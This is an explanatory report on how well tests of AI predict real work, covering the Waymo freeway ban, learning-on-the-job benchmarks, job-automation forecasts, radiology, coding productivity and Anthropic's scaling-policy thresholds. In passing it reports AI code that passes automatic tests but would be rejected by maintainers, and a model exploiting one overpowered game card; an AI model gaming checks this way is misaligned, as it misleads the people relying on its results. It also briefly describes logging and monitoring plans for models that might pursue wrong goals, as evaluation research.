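On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic on another freeway. Similar incidents had happened in May, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways and barred them.

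California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after they kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo must now show that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to the state's freeways. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other cities. It was the second time that year that Waymo's freeway rides in California had stopped (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

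Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. They would therefore not have changed its crash rate, even if that rate had included freeways. A crash record can miss dangerous driving behavior until somebody gets hurt, and workers in a construction zone have little protection from a car that drives into it.

Construction zones are a well-known hazard, and Waymo knew after May that its cars had trouble with them. But the arrangement of cones, signs and parked machines may differ from one closure to the next, so a car that handles a dozen correctly may still misread another. A tester who checks "construction zone" off a list of situations may have tested very few of these arrangements.

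Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats every mile as a separate chance of failure. This is reasonable for human drivers, who mostly make their own mistakes, but cars that run the same software can share a flaw. If three of them enter the same closure and fail in the same way, that is closer to one mistake made three times. A fleet can have an excellent average and still fail repeatedly in situations that expose a shared flaw. An office that used the same AI for all its funds would run a similar risk. If the AI misread ZAr as rand, it could make the mistake in every fund that held a South African share.

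The ban shows that a very good average over hundreds of millions of miles did not settle whether the cars could handle one uncommon situation on one type of road. It doesn't show that the cars were worse than people, who also drive into closed lanes.

### How each kind of test treats rare situations

Testers tend to remove rare situations when they prepare the items for a task test. Reviewers for GDPval and DAYJOB, for example, made sure that each task came with enough material. Such checks are reasonable, because testers learn little about an AI from a task that nobody can solve. But in real work, a file may be missing, two experts may disagree about the right answer, or a client may be wrong about what the firm agreed to do. Tasks with these features are more likely to fail a review, which makes the test more orderly than the job.

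Wang and colleagues found that many benchmarks simplify work by leaving out important context or steps. In their sample, 27% of the items required only one kind of activity. An accountant might have to read a price, question a colleague and change a report within an hour.

An advantage of task tests is that testers can deliberately put rare situations back in. A tester can write 100 versions of the error with the South African share, using different currencies and documents, and measure how often the AI catches it. A firm might wait decades for that many real examples.

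The resulting score depends on the mixture of situations that the tester chose, so it doesn't show how often the AI would fail at work. To estimate that, the tester has to multiply the failure rate in each kind of situation by how often that kind occurs, then add up the results:

$$F = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

Here $f_i$ is the failure rate in situation $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of real work in which that situation arises. If an AI misses half of the planted pricing errors but such errors affect only one report in 1,000, they add 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Even that may be too much if a single missed error is as large as the one in the fund reports. Measuring $w_i$ requires a log of real work, like the accountant's.

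Trials in real jobs include situations that nobody planned, such as the 120 eggs in a café without a stove. But these trials are much too short and too few to show how often an AI fails in rare situations. If something happens to a business once in ten years on average, a one-year trial has about a 10% chance of including it. Testers would have to run about 30 businesses for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would learn very little about the AI's failure rate from a single success or failure.

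Simulated jobs allow many more trials, because a computer can run a year of business again and again. But they include only the rare events that their designers wrote. In Vending-Bench 2, suppliers cheat and deliveries arrive late because Andon Labs designed the simulation that way. Running it 1,000 times would produce good estimates of how an agent handles these problems, but no information about how it would handle a problem that Andon Labs left out.

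Waymo has a very large number of trials in real conditions, but it got most of them by carrying passengers. Its 271 million miles are good evidence for deciding whether to keep the cars on city streets, but they were not available for the first decision to let the cars drive without a person at the wheel.

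## Can AI handle situations missing from its training?

Every workplace has situations that an AI never practised in training. The AI may still handle them by applying what it learned elsewhere, or by learning on the job, which means getting better at a particular job by doing it. In July 2026, leading models barely improved from playing the same board game up to 30 times. A few months later, the best models did improve with practice, although most of the evidence comes from games and other work with clear feedback.

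### How models acquire work skills

A language model responds to text according to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. The model picks up facts and ways of reasoning, but the text seldom records how people do their jobs. *EdgeBench* (2026), by the research group ByteDance Seed, notes that the text lacks private records and internal tools. It also lacks most of the trial and error behind a finished document.

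Developers therefore add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. The attempts take place in environments, which are simulated settings with files, tools and a way to check the result. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

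According to Patel's later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the developer has to be able to replay a task as well as check its result. For a programming task, the developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the software and see which approaches work. Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried to practise on its checkout page. Patel thinks this is one reason AI has improved more slowly at using websites than at programming. Developers can build copies of common websites, though this has taken a lot of labour so far. Nobody can copy a court case or an election campaign and rerun it to find out which decision mattered, and the result may take years to arrive.

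### Why test scores can rise faster than ability

Suppose a developer builds an environment in which agents check thousands of fund reports in one accounting system. Scores on similar tests will rise. The agents may or may not also get better at using a different system or explaining an error to an angry client. If $g_1$ is the gain on tasks that resemble the training environments, $g_2$ is the gain on other tasks, and $s$ is the share of tasks that resemble the environments, the average gain is

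$$G = s\,g_1 + (1-s)\,g_2$$

Suppose training adds $g_1 = 30$ percentage points on tasks that resemble the training environments and $g_2 = 5$ on other tasks. If 90% of a benchmark's tasks resemble the environments, the benchmark score would rise by 27.5 points. Performance on a job where only 40% of the tasks do would improve by 15 points. If the model generalised perfectly, $g_1$ and $g_2$ would be equal, and so would the gains on the benchmark and the job.

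Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores in very different fields tend to rise together, and offers two possible explanations. Developers may be buying training data for each field in turn, or the models may be getting better at something general that helps in every field. Public scores don't show how much each contributes. Only general improvement would give an employer much reason to expect progress in work that no developer has trained for.

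### Patel's case for learning on the job

Patel infers from AI developers' spending that they expect models to remain poor at learning on the job. The developers pay to train models on one application after another, which would have little point if the models were about to learn new work by themselves. People, by contrast, don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work.

A developer may teach a model Excel simply because customers will pay for that now, which weakens this inference. It may also be more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company.

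The essay's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel objected that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task. A new colleague could learn both tasks from experience and a few spoken corrections.

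In Patel's view, people make about a hundred such judgements a day, and these vary from person to person and day to day. A fund accountant might learn that one broker often corrects prices late and that one client wants a phone call before any bad news. No developer could put all this into a model in advance, so Patel concludes that a fixed set of skills can't automate even a single job.

Patel's December 2025 essay predicted gradual progress, with AI learning at a human level perhaps five to ten years away. Patel also rejected the idea that developers could reach that level sooner by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers solve the problem. Patel found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. But a researcher can work out how to build an ability without having it, just as engineers who can't fly design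 aircraft.

### Could AI manage without learning as people do?

Some researchers reply that an AI doesn't have to learn the way a new employee does. When it seems unable to learn, it may often just lack information, because hardly anyone has put all their messages, past work and corrections in a form that a model can search. A system that read the relevant parts before each task could behave like an experienced colleague without any change to its weights. On this view, the remaining problem is mostly engineering.

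Another reply is that the gap between models and people is a matter of degree. People often learn by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and models could learn in much the same way through reinforcement learning, using a colleague's comments and their own checks. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need far more examples. Developers might make up for this by using more computing power, having the AI build its own practice environments, and training a model once and running many copies.

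In a later essay, Patel describes a similar idea called "dreaming", in which an AI simulates the workplace it has seen and practices there. Patel calls this speculative because a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game.

The simplest substitute for learning is to take notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on a forum about AI, describes an AI that ends each task by writing two things. Short "memories", such as the fact that a company prefers to communicate in German, stay in its context, the text that the model can take into account at once. Longer documentation goes into files that it can look up. Suppose the context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of it. If the AI does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half lasts

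$$\frac{500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

By then, a newer model may be available to take over the notes and shorten them. The essay concedes that this works only partly so far, because the AI has to guess what a fresh copy of itself will not know. The essay proposes training models with a reward for notes that help later copies and a penalty for length, but it reports no experiment.

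Notes work best for facts. Patel compares an AI that relies on them to a series of saxophone students, each of whom tries the instrument once and leaves written advice for the next beginner. The macrophage example has the same difficulty, since recognising the cell may depend on knowledge that is hard to put into words. However, an AI's notes could also include labelled pictures for it to compare with new slides.

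Keeping everything in context also takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, uses 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in context, about 35 million times the roughly 0.075 bits that pretraining stored in its weights for each training token. Newer designs need less memory per token, but Patel still expects that models will have to move what they learn into their weights, keeping a few useful lessons instead of a full record.

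Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, already updates its weights based on which suggestions they accept. But it learns from more than 400 million requests a day, and one firm's accountants could never supply that much feedback. A method called on-policy self-distillation might need less feedback. It trains the model to respond as it would if a week's experience were still in its context. Patel thinks AI might use this or a similar method to learn from real work by the end of 2027.

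### Rare programming languages and unfamiliar games

Some evidence suggests that models can already apply their skills well beyond what they have practised. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark, an AI must write large software packages from scratch. Epoch AI reports that models do nearly as well in programming languages that seldom appear in training data as in common ones. Models have also improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it.

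These results make it hard to argue that models only repeat what they have practised. But a rare programming language shares most of its ideas with common ones, and a program can check code written in either. Epoch AI considers it less clear how well models generalise to work that is harder to check, which includes much office work.

ARC-AGI-3 goes further by removing the instructions. It is a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI copes with new problems. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal. To score 100%, it must complete every level in no more moves than a typical person needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and the standard for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed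 it.

Scores were very low at first. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) gives a verified score of 0.51% at the launch in March 2026 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. The standard one let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other used OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

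| Astra's reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with OpenAI's memory features at the lowest reasoning setting than with only its own notes at the highest. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what Astra could retain while it played. This supports the claim that a model can learn something new within its context, and suggests that a model's own notes are a poor substitute for a fuller memory.

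Astra also learned efficiently. With its reasoning preserved and effort set to the maximum, it needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

Adding software around a model, called a scaffold, can also reveal an ability to learn that an earlier test missed. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without this scaffold and 95.4% with it. The comparison somewhat favors the scaffold, because the researchers reran low-scoring games and kept the better result, and anyone designing a scaffold could study the public games. But these advantages are unlikely to explain an 82-point rise.

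ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and they respond immediately to every move. Office work rarely has any of these features, and Astra fell short of the standard for staff on the tasks from Epoch AI's own office.

### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

A model that works out a small puzzle may still fail to improve at something that takes weeks to master. To test this, Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. The part they played has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models could read the rules and keep notes, and Epoch AI told them that only their last games would count.

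Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes the first results, from July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did no better after 30 games than at the start. Careless play causes "fatigue", which uses up a player's cards and shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, and random play takes 3.5. The models also tried few of the possible sets of cards, although they had many practice games to experiment with. A guide by an experienced player helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

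Epoch AI later changed the test to separate learning from initial skill. It now compares a model's better score in the last two of ten games with its better score when it gets only two games and has to do its best immediately:

$$L = S_{10} - S_{2}$$

A model that starts well but learns nothing has a learning score, $L$, of zero. At the time of an outside audit in July, the models' learning scores were negative or too close to zero to distinguish from chance. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models two to three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

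The human comparison comes from 13 people who played under similar conditions for up to 60 hours. Epoch AI measured each person's improvement by subtracting the better score of their first two games from the better score of their last two. Some may have used the early games to explore, which would make their improvement look larger than it was. Epoch AI saw no sign that anyone had deliberately sacrificed their scores in those games, but if some did, the models may be even closer to people than measured.

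GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to the list of reports on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card, because the test should measure more than whether a player finds "one weird trick". The ban makes sense for a test of broad learning, but an employer would welcome a worker who found such an effective trick, as long as it was honest.

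The auditors questioned how well the test measures learning. They found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to test. It did agree that better software might help models learn more. A larger memory did not always help. Before September, Claude Fable 5 scored about 12 percentage points worse with a smaller memory, while GPT-5.5 scored about 13 points better.

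### Learning during a long task

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* studied how AI agents learn on work that is closer to a job. Its 134 tasks, in fields such as science, software, finance and law, take a human expert an average of 57 hours. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. They can test their work themselves and submit it to a separate judge, which returns scores or comments without revealing the hidden test material.

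Progress on a single task was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Averaged over all the tasks, however, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the model would eventually reach, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half that score, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the score rises. If a model had a $t_{\text{mid}}$ of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1, it would reach a third of its highest score after one hour and 86% after 12 hours. A tester who stopped the model after one hour would see less than half the score it could reach in a day.

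The curve shows the agent's best score so far, so it can never fall, and it would rise even if the agent made many unrelated attempts and got lucky once. To check for this, the researchers compared continuous work with repeated fresh starts, and continuous work did better. They also estimate that leading agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months since September 2025.

These agents got much better feedback than most employees do. A fund accountant can't submit a report to a hidden judge every hour and see whether the score goes up. Each run also covers a single task, so it can't show whether the agent's experience would help it with the next one. Another benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, tests this with 301 tasks in six sequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its earlier experience kept in context leads the benchmark, slightly ahead of the same model in Anthropic's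 programming agent, Claude Code. The top systems use older models, so newer ones may do better.

### What each outcome would mean for testing

If models generalise well, a test doesn't have to contain every variation of a task. A good score on fund reports in one accounting system would be useful evidence of how the model would do in another, and a tester could spend more effort on tasks that had been overlooked. To check how well a model generalises, the tester could give it pairs of tasks that differ only in how familiar they are. One report might use a common accounting system and the other a system the firm built itself, with a manual for the model to read. The gap between the two scores would show how far to discount scores on a benchmark of familiar tasks. MirrorCode's comparison of common and rare programming languages is a test of this kind.

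If models learn on the job, a test on the first day underestimates them, as it would a new employee. The tester would need to test them again after some weeks and give the same new work to a fresh copy of the model. If the experienced copy handled 90% of the new reports correctly and the fresh copy 80%, experience would account for ten percentage points. Without the fresh copy, the tester couldn't tell whether the model had learned or the work had become easier. The tester should also record how many hours people spent correcting the AI, because a firm might have to train its AI for six months, and the final score doesn't show that work.

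Published scores would then become less useful to employers. Copies of the same model at different firms would gather different experience, and a benchmark would measure only what they had in common at the start. A copy might also learn something false. For example, after finding a share price entered in cents by mistake, it might treat every suspiciously high price as the same error and reject correct prices that had jumped because of a reverse stock split, in which a company merges its shares into fewer, more valuable ones. A test of an experienced AI should therefore include cases where its new habits are wrong.

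If a model neither generalises well nor learns much from experience, an employer has to test it on material very close to the actual work, and test it again whenever the work changes. The right approach currently depends on the kind of work. There is good evidence that leading models adapt to unfamiliar material in programming and other work that a program can check. Results from games and EdgeBench are of little use for predicting how well a model will make judgements like the biologist's, where feedback is rare and nobody scores the outcome, so a trial in the laboratory itself would be a better guide.

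## Have task scores predicted what happened to real jobs?

Some forecasts of which jobs machines will take over are now old enough to compare with events. Measures based on tasks have predicted fairly well which workers AI would affect first, but they have predicted poorly how many workers employers would still want. Forecasts also vary greatly depending on whether the forecaster judges tasks or whole occupations.

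### 47% of jobs, or 9%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated how much US employment computers could take over. With a group of AI researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one automatable only if they thought machines could do all its tasks. They then trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine O*NET ratings of things that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and 47% of US workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%.

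The model ranked occupations labelled automatable above those labelled not automatable in about 89% of pairs. This shows that the researchers had labelled occupations consistently, but their labels could still have been wrong.

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) applied the same scores to individual workers, using an international survey in which people report what they do at work. They estimated how the scores varied with these tasks and with factors such as education and firm size, then calculated a new score for each person. Only 9% of US workers scored 70% or higher.

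Bookkeeping clerks show why the number fell so far. Frey and Osborne had given the occupation a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of the clerks did their jobs with no group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a probability of 92%, but only 4% did their jobs with neither.

The two studies therefore differ little on what machines can do. Suppose an occupation has a score of 75%. If it is judged as a whole, all its workers count as being at high risk. If workers are scored individually, and half score 65% and half 85%, the average is the same but only half count as being at high risk. Part of the drop may also come from the method. A statistical model that explains only some of the differences between jobs tends to make predictions closer to the average, so fewer people score above any high threshold.

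Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment, although people have often read the 47% as one. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs might become automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", and declined to estimate how many firms would automate them. Arntz and colleagues wrote that jobs at risk might survive because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for new work.

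Frey and Osborne's predicted order of automation is easier to check. They expected most transport, office and factory work to be automated first and thought creativity would protect scientists, engineers and artists for longer. AI has since become very good at programming, mathematics and making images, so at least that part of the ranking looks wrong. Their experts judged whole occupations but still had to guess which abilities machines would gain first.

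### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Surveys of AI researchers show an even stranger gap between tasks and occupations. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts gave each outcome a 50% chance.

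| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The 2016 survey's date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives it as 122 years after the survey. The later dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

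Machines that could do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation, unless an occupation includes something that respondents don't think of as a task. Such overlooked work might explain some of the gap, but the survey didn't ask about it. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and suggest several other causes. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or estimated when firms would adopt the machines, although the instructions said "Think feasibility, not adoption".

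Researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task was 17 years away when they had to name the year, but 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years. The forecasts depend too much on wording for anyone to treat the 69-year gap as a measurement of how much of a job lies outside its tasks.

The 2023 survey asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, and respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. But The Argument points out that software engineers were among the first workers affected by AI.

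For the latest survey round that AI Impacts lists, from 2024, its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up respondents' expectations as "sooner than we thought". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a separate expert panel's median forecast of 2050 for a milestone that combines whole jobs and single tasks. To reach it, AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The other 10% could still include the work that keeps a person in the job.

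### Radiology after Hinton's prediction

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy* that radiology is now one of the best-paid medical specialties and one of the hardest to recruit for.

Hinton was at least partly right about the scans. In 2017, researchers at Stanford built CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, clinics that used AI found 29% more cancers while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. But in *The algorithm will see you now*, an essay on AI in radiology, Deena Mousa (2025) notes that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that were not in a model's training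 data. Many models also check for only one condition, while a radiologist has to notice any problem a scan shows.

Reading scans is also a smaller part of a radiologist's job than outsiders tend to assume. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients, advise surgeons, teach junior doctors and sign the diagnosis, which makes them legally responsible for it.

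If AI took over all the interpretation and nobody had to check it, a radiologist could handle at most about 1.56 times as many cases (1/0.64). Hospitals would then need 36% fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same, but just as many as now if it rose by 56%. Even an accurate test of scan reading can't show how the number of scans will change.

Demand for radiologists has been strong so far. Mousa reports that US residency programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so most of the increase was inflation. But pay still rose faster than prices, which would be unlikely if AI were making radiologists redundant.

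Good test scores could still lead to job losses, including in radiology, where better models or a rule that let AI sign off on normal scans could reduce the number of posts. But following Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have made a shortage worse.

### Twice the code, a few more releases

Task scores should predict changes to jobs better in programming than in other fields, because software can check much of the work, firms adopt new tools quickly, and no law requires a licensed programmer to sign the code. But code can pass a test and still not be something a colleague will use.

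In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of it ready to use as it stood. Common problems were missing tests for the new code, poor formatting and code that others would find hard to work with.

In March 2026, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review AI solutions to a well-known benchmark of software repairs. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject good human work. The benchmark therefore overstated how much work was finished. However, the agents, which were models from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to respond to comments as a programmer normally would, and they might have fixed many of the faults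 with that feedback.

Newer evidence comes from firms that already use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. That is encouraging about quality, because bad changes often have to be reversed. But developers told to double their output may also split their work into smaller pieces, and a count of pull requests gives a new feature the same weight as a corrected typo.

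Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads didn't increase as much as coding activity either.

Some of the extra code may have made existing products safer or easier to maintain, which wouldn't show up as a release. Some may still be waiting for review. The Argument gives the example of a writer who finishes three extra articles a week and needs editors who can keep up. A benchmark that measures only how fast AI writes code wouldn't include the delay in review, which begins after the benchmark ends.

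### Where lower hiring has followed task scores

Employment can fall among the people who do most of the tasks that AI is good at, even when total employment does not. Economists call an occupation exposed to AI if AI could speed up many of its tasks. The Argument cites research in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as programming, fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) puts the employment gap between young people in the most exposed jobs and their peers at 19%.

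This is the best evidence in favour of task measures, since young people later did worse in the occupations that the measures had rated as more exposed. Coy reports the economist Luis Garicano's explanation that junior employees do simple, tedious work in exchange for learning the senior job. If AI does that work for almost nothing, the junior has little left to offer in return for the training. A senior colleague with the same job title may lose only the tedious part of the day, so a single exposure score for the occupation would describe both workers badly.

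Other countries show a weaker pattern. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear drop in total employment in those occupations. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (Head Topics, November 2026). Young people in Canada were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must have been at least partly responsible. In the United States, many technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would also hurt young programmers.

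The Argument also cites research in which jobs grew about one percentage point faster in highly exposed industries than in others. This is consistent with the decline among young people, because a software company can hire fewer beginners and still grow by taking on experienced programmers and sales staff.

In a poll of 1,250 employed US adults, about 3% reported losing a job because of AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% had moved into a role that AI had created and 9% had received a promotion linked to AI, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Because the poll included only people with a job, it missed anyone who had lost one and not found another, as well as graduates who had never been hired.

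### What a better test could detect

When AI does well on tasks but employment barely changes, the AI may still be unable to do some of the work. A better test can detect this. METR's maintainers found faults in code that had passed the automatic tests. A hospital could test a model on its own unselected scans instead of a curated collection.

A model's score is the same however slowly firms adopt it. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults who use AI at work. They found that 59% of the staff said AI let them finish a task it suits in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the other users. Anthropic's staff may have better tools and more practice, but they also do more of the work that AI is best at, so adoption can't explain the whole difference. The gap in expectations is even wider. Over half of the staff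 think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they do now, compared with 5% of US workers.

Slow adoption can also result from the limits of what AI can do. The Argument expects companies to hold back from handing over complex work until AI pursues goals reliably, because reorganising a firm around it is expensive. A researcher could test whether a firm is slow or sensibly cautious by offering the same model and training to a random half of its teams. If those teams soon finished much more work, the obstacle was probably adoption, but if they tried the model and gave up on it, the obstacle was more likely the model itself.

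Rules and liability can keep a person in a job even when AI does the work perfectly. A doctor's office that replaces its scheduler with AI still has to get permission to handle patients' records. A test can't change who is liable for a missed tumour, but it can give a regulator or an insurer the error rate they need to reconsider the rule. They would want to know how often the AI makes a dangerous mistake, which an average score doesn't show.

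Rising demand is completely outside the test. Suppose AI makes each worker $A$ times as productive, labour is the only cost, and firms pass all the savings on to customers. If a price cut of 1% raises sales by about $\varepsilon$ percent, employment changes by a factor of

$$\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}} = A^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If productivity doubles, firms need 29% fewer workers when the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is 0.5, but 41% more when it is 1.5, even though the AI and its task scores are identical in both cases. Cash machines are an example of the second case because they made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

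Even if employment rises, pay may not. Gans describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the expert or the simple part of a job. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine entries, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do may earn more. If it takes over the difficult part, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while pay falls. A count of exposed tasks doesn't distinguish between these cases. Recording how much expertise each task needs would help predict whether pay will rise or fall, but predicting employment would still require data on customers. In software, downloads have not kept up with the growth in code, which is an early sign that customers may not want twice as much software.

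## How do AI developers judge whether a model could replace a researcher?

AI developers have more reason than most employers to find out early whether a model can replace their researchers, because such a model could also help build its successor. New models might then arrive before people have finished checking the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore made the ability to automate AI research a threshold in their safety rules, and they promise stronger precautions once a model reaches it. Both companies have described this threshold by comparing AI with employees, and both admit that it is hard to measure.

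### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company would then have to protect the model's weights from theft by non-state attackers and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals.

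A model would reach the higher threshold if it caused two years of progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, more computing power and better methods had together made training leading models about 35 times more effective each year. At that rate, two years of progress would make training $35^2$, or roughly 1,000, times more effective.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the threshold is now met if models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. None of the policy's thresholds refers to an entry-level researcher.

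The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. Anthropic lists its own plans, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

Anthropic revised the second condition twice in 2026. As Anthropic (2026) explained in April, readers could have taken the February wording to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, when the company meant that AI was progressing twice as fast. A simple model shows why the difference matters:

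$$\text{rate of progress} = L^{\alpha}\, C^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research work, $C$ is the computing power for experiments, and $\alpha$ is the relative importance of research work. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and computing power stays the same, doubling research work speeds up progress by only 41%. To double the rate of progress, researchers would have to become four times as productive.

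The July revision dealt with a different case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI tools doubled it back to normal. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall rate would be unchanged and might well stay that way. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI's assistant and superhuman scientist

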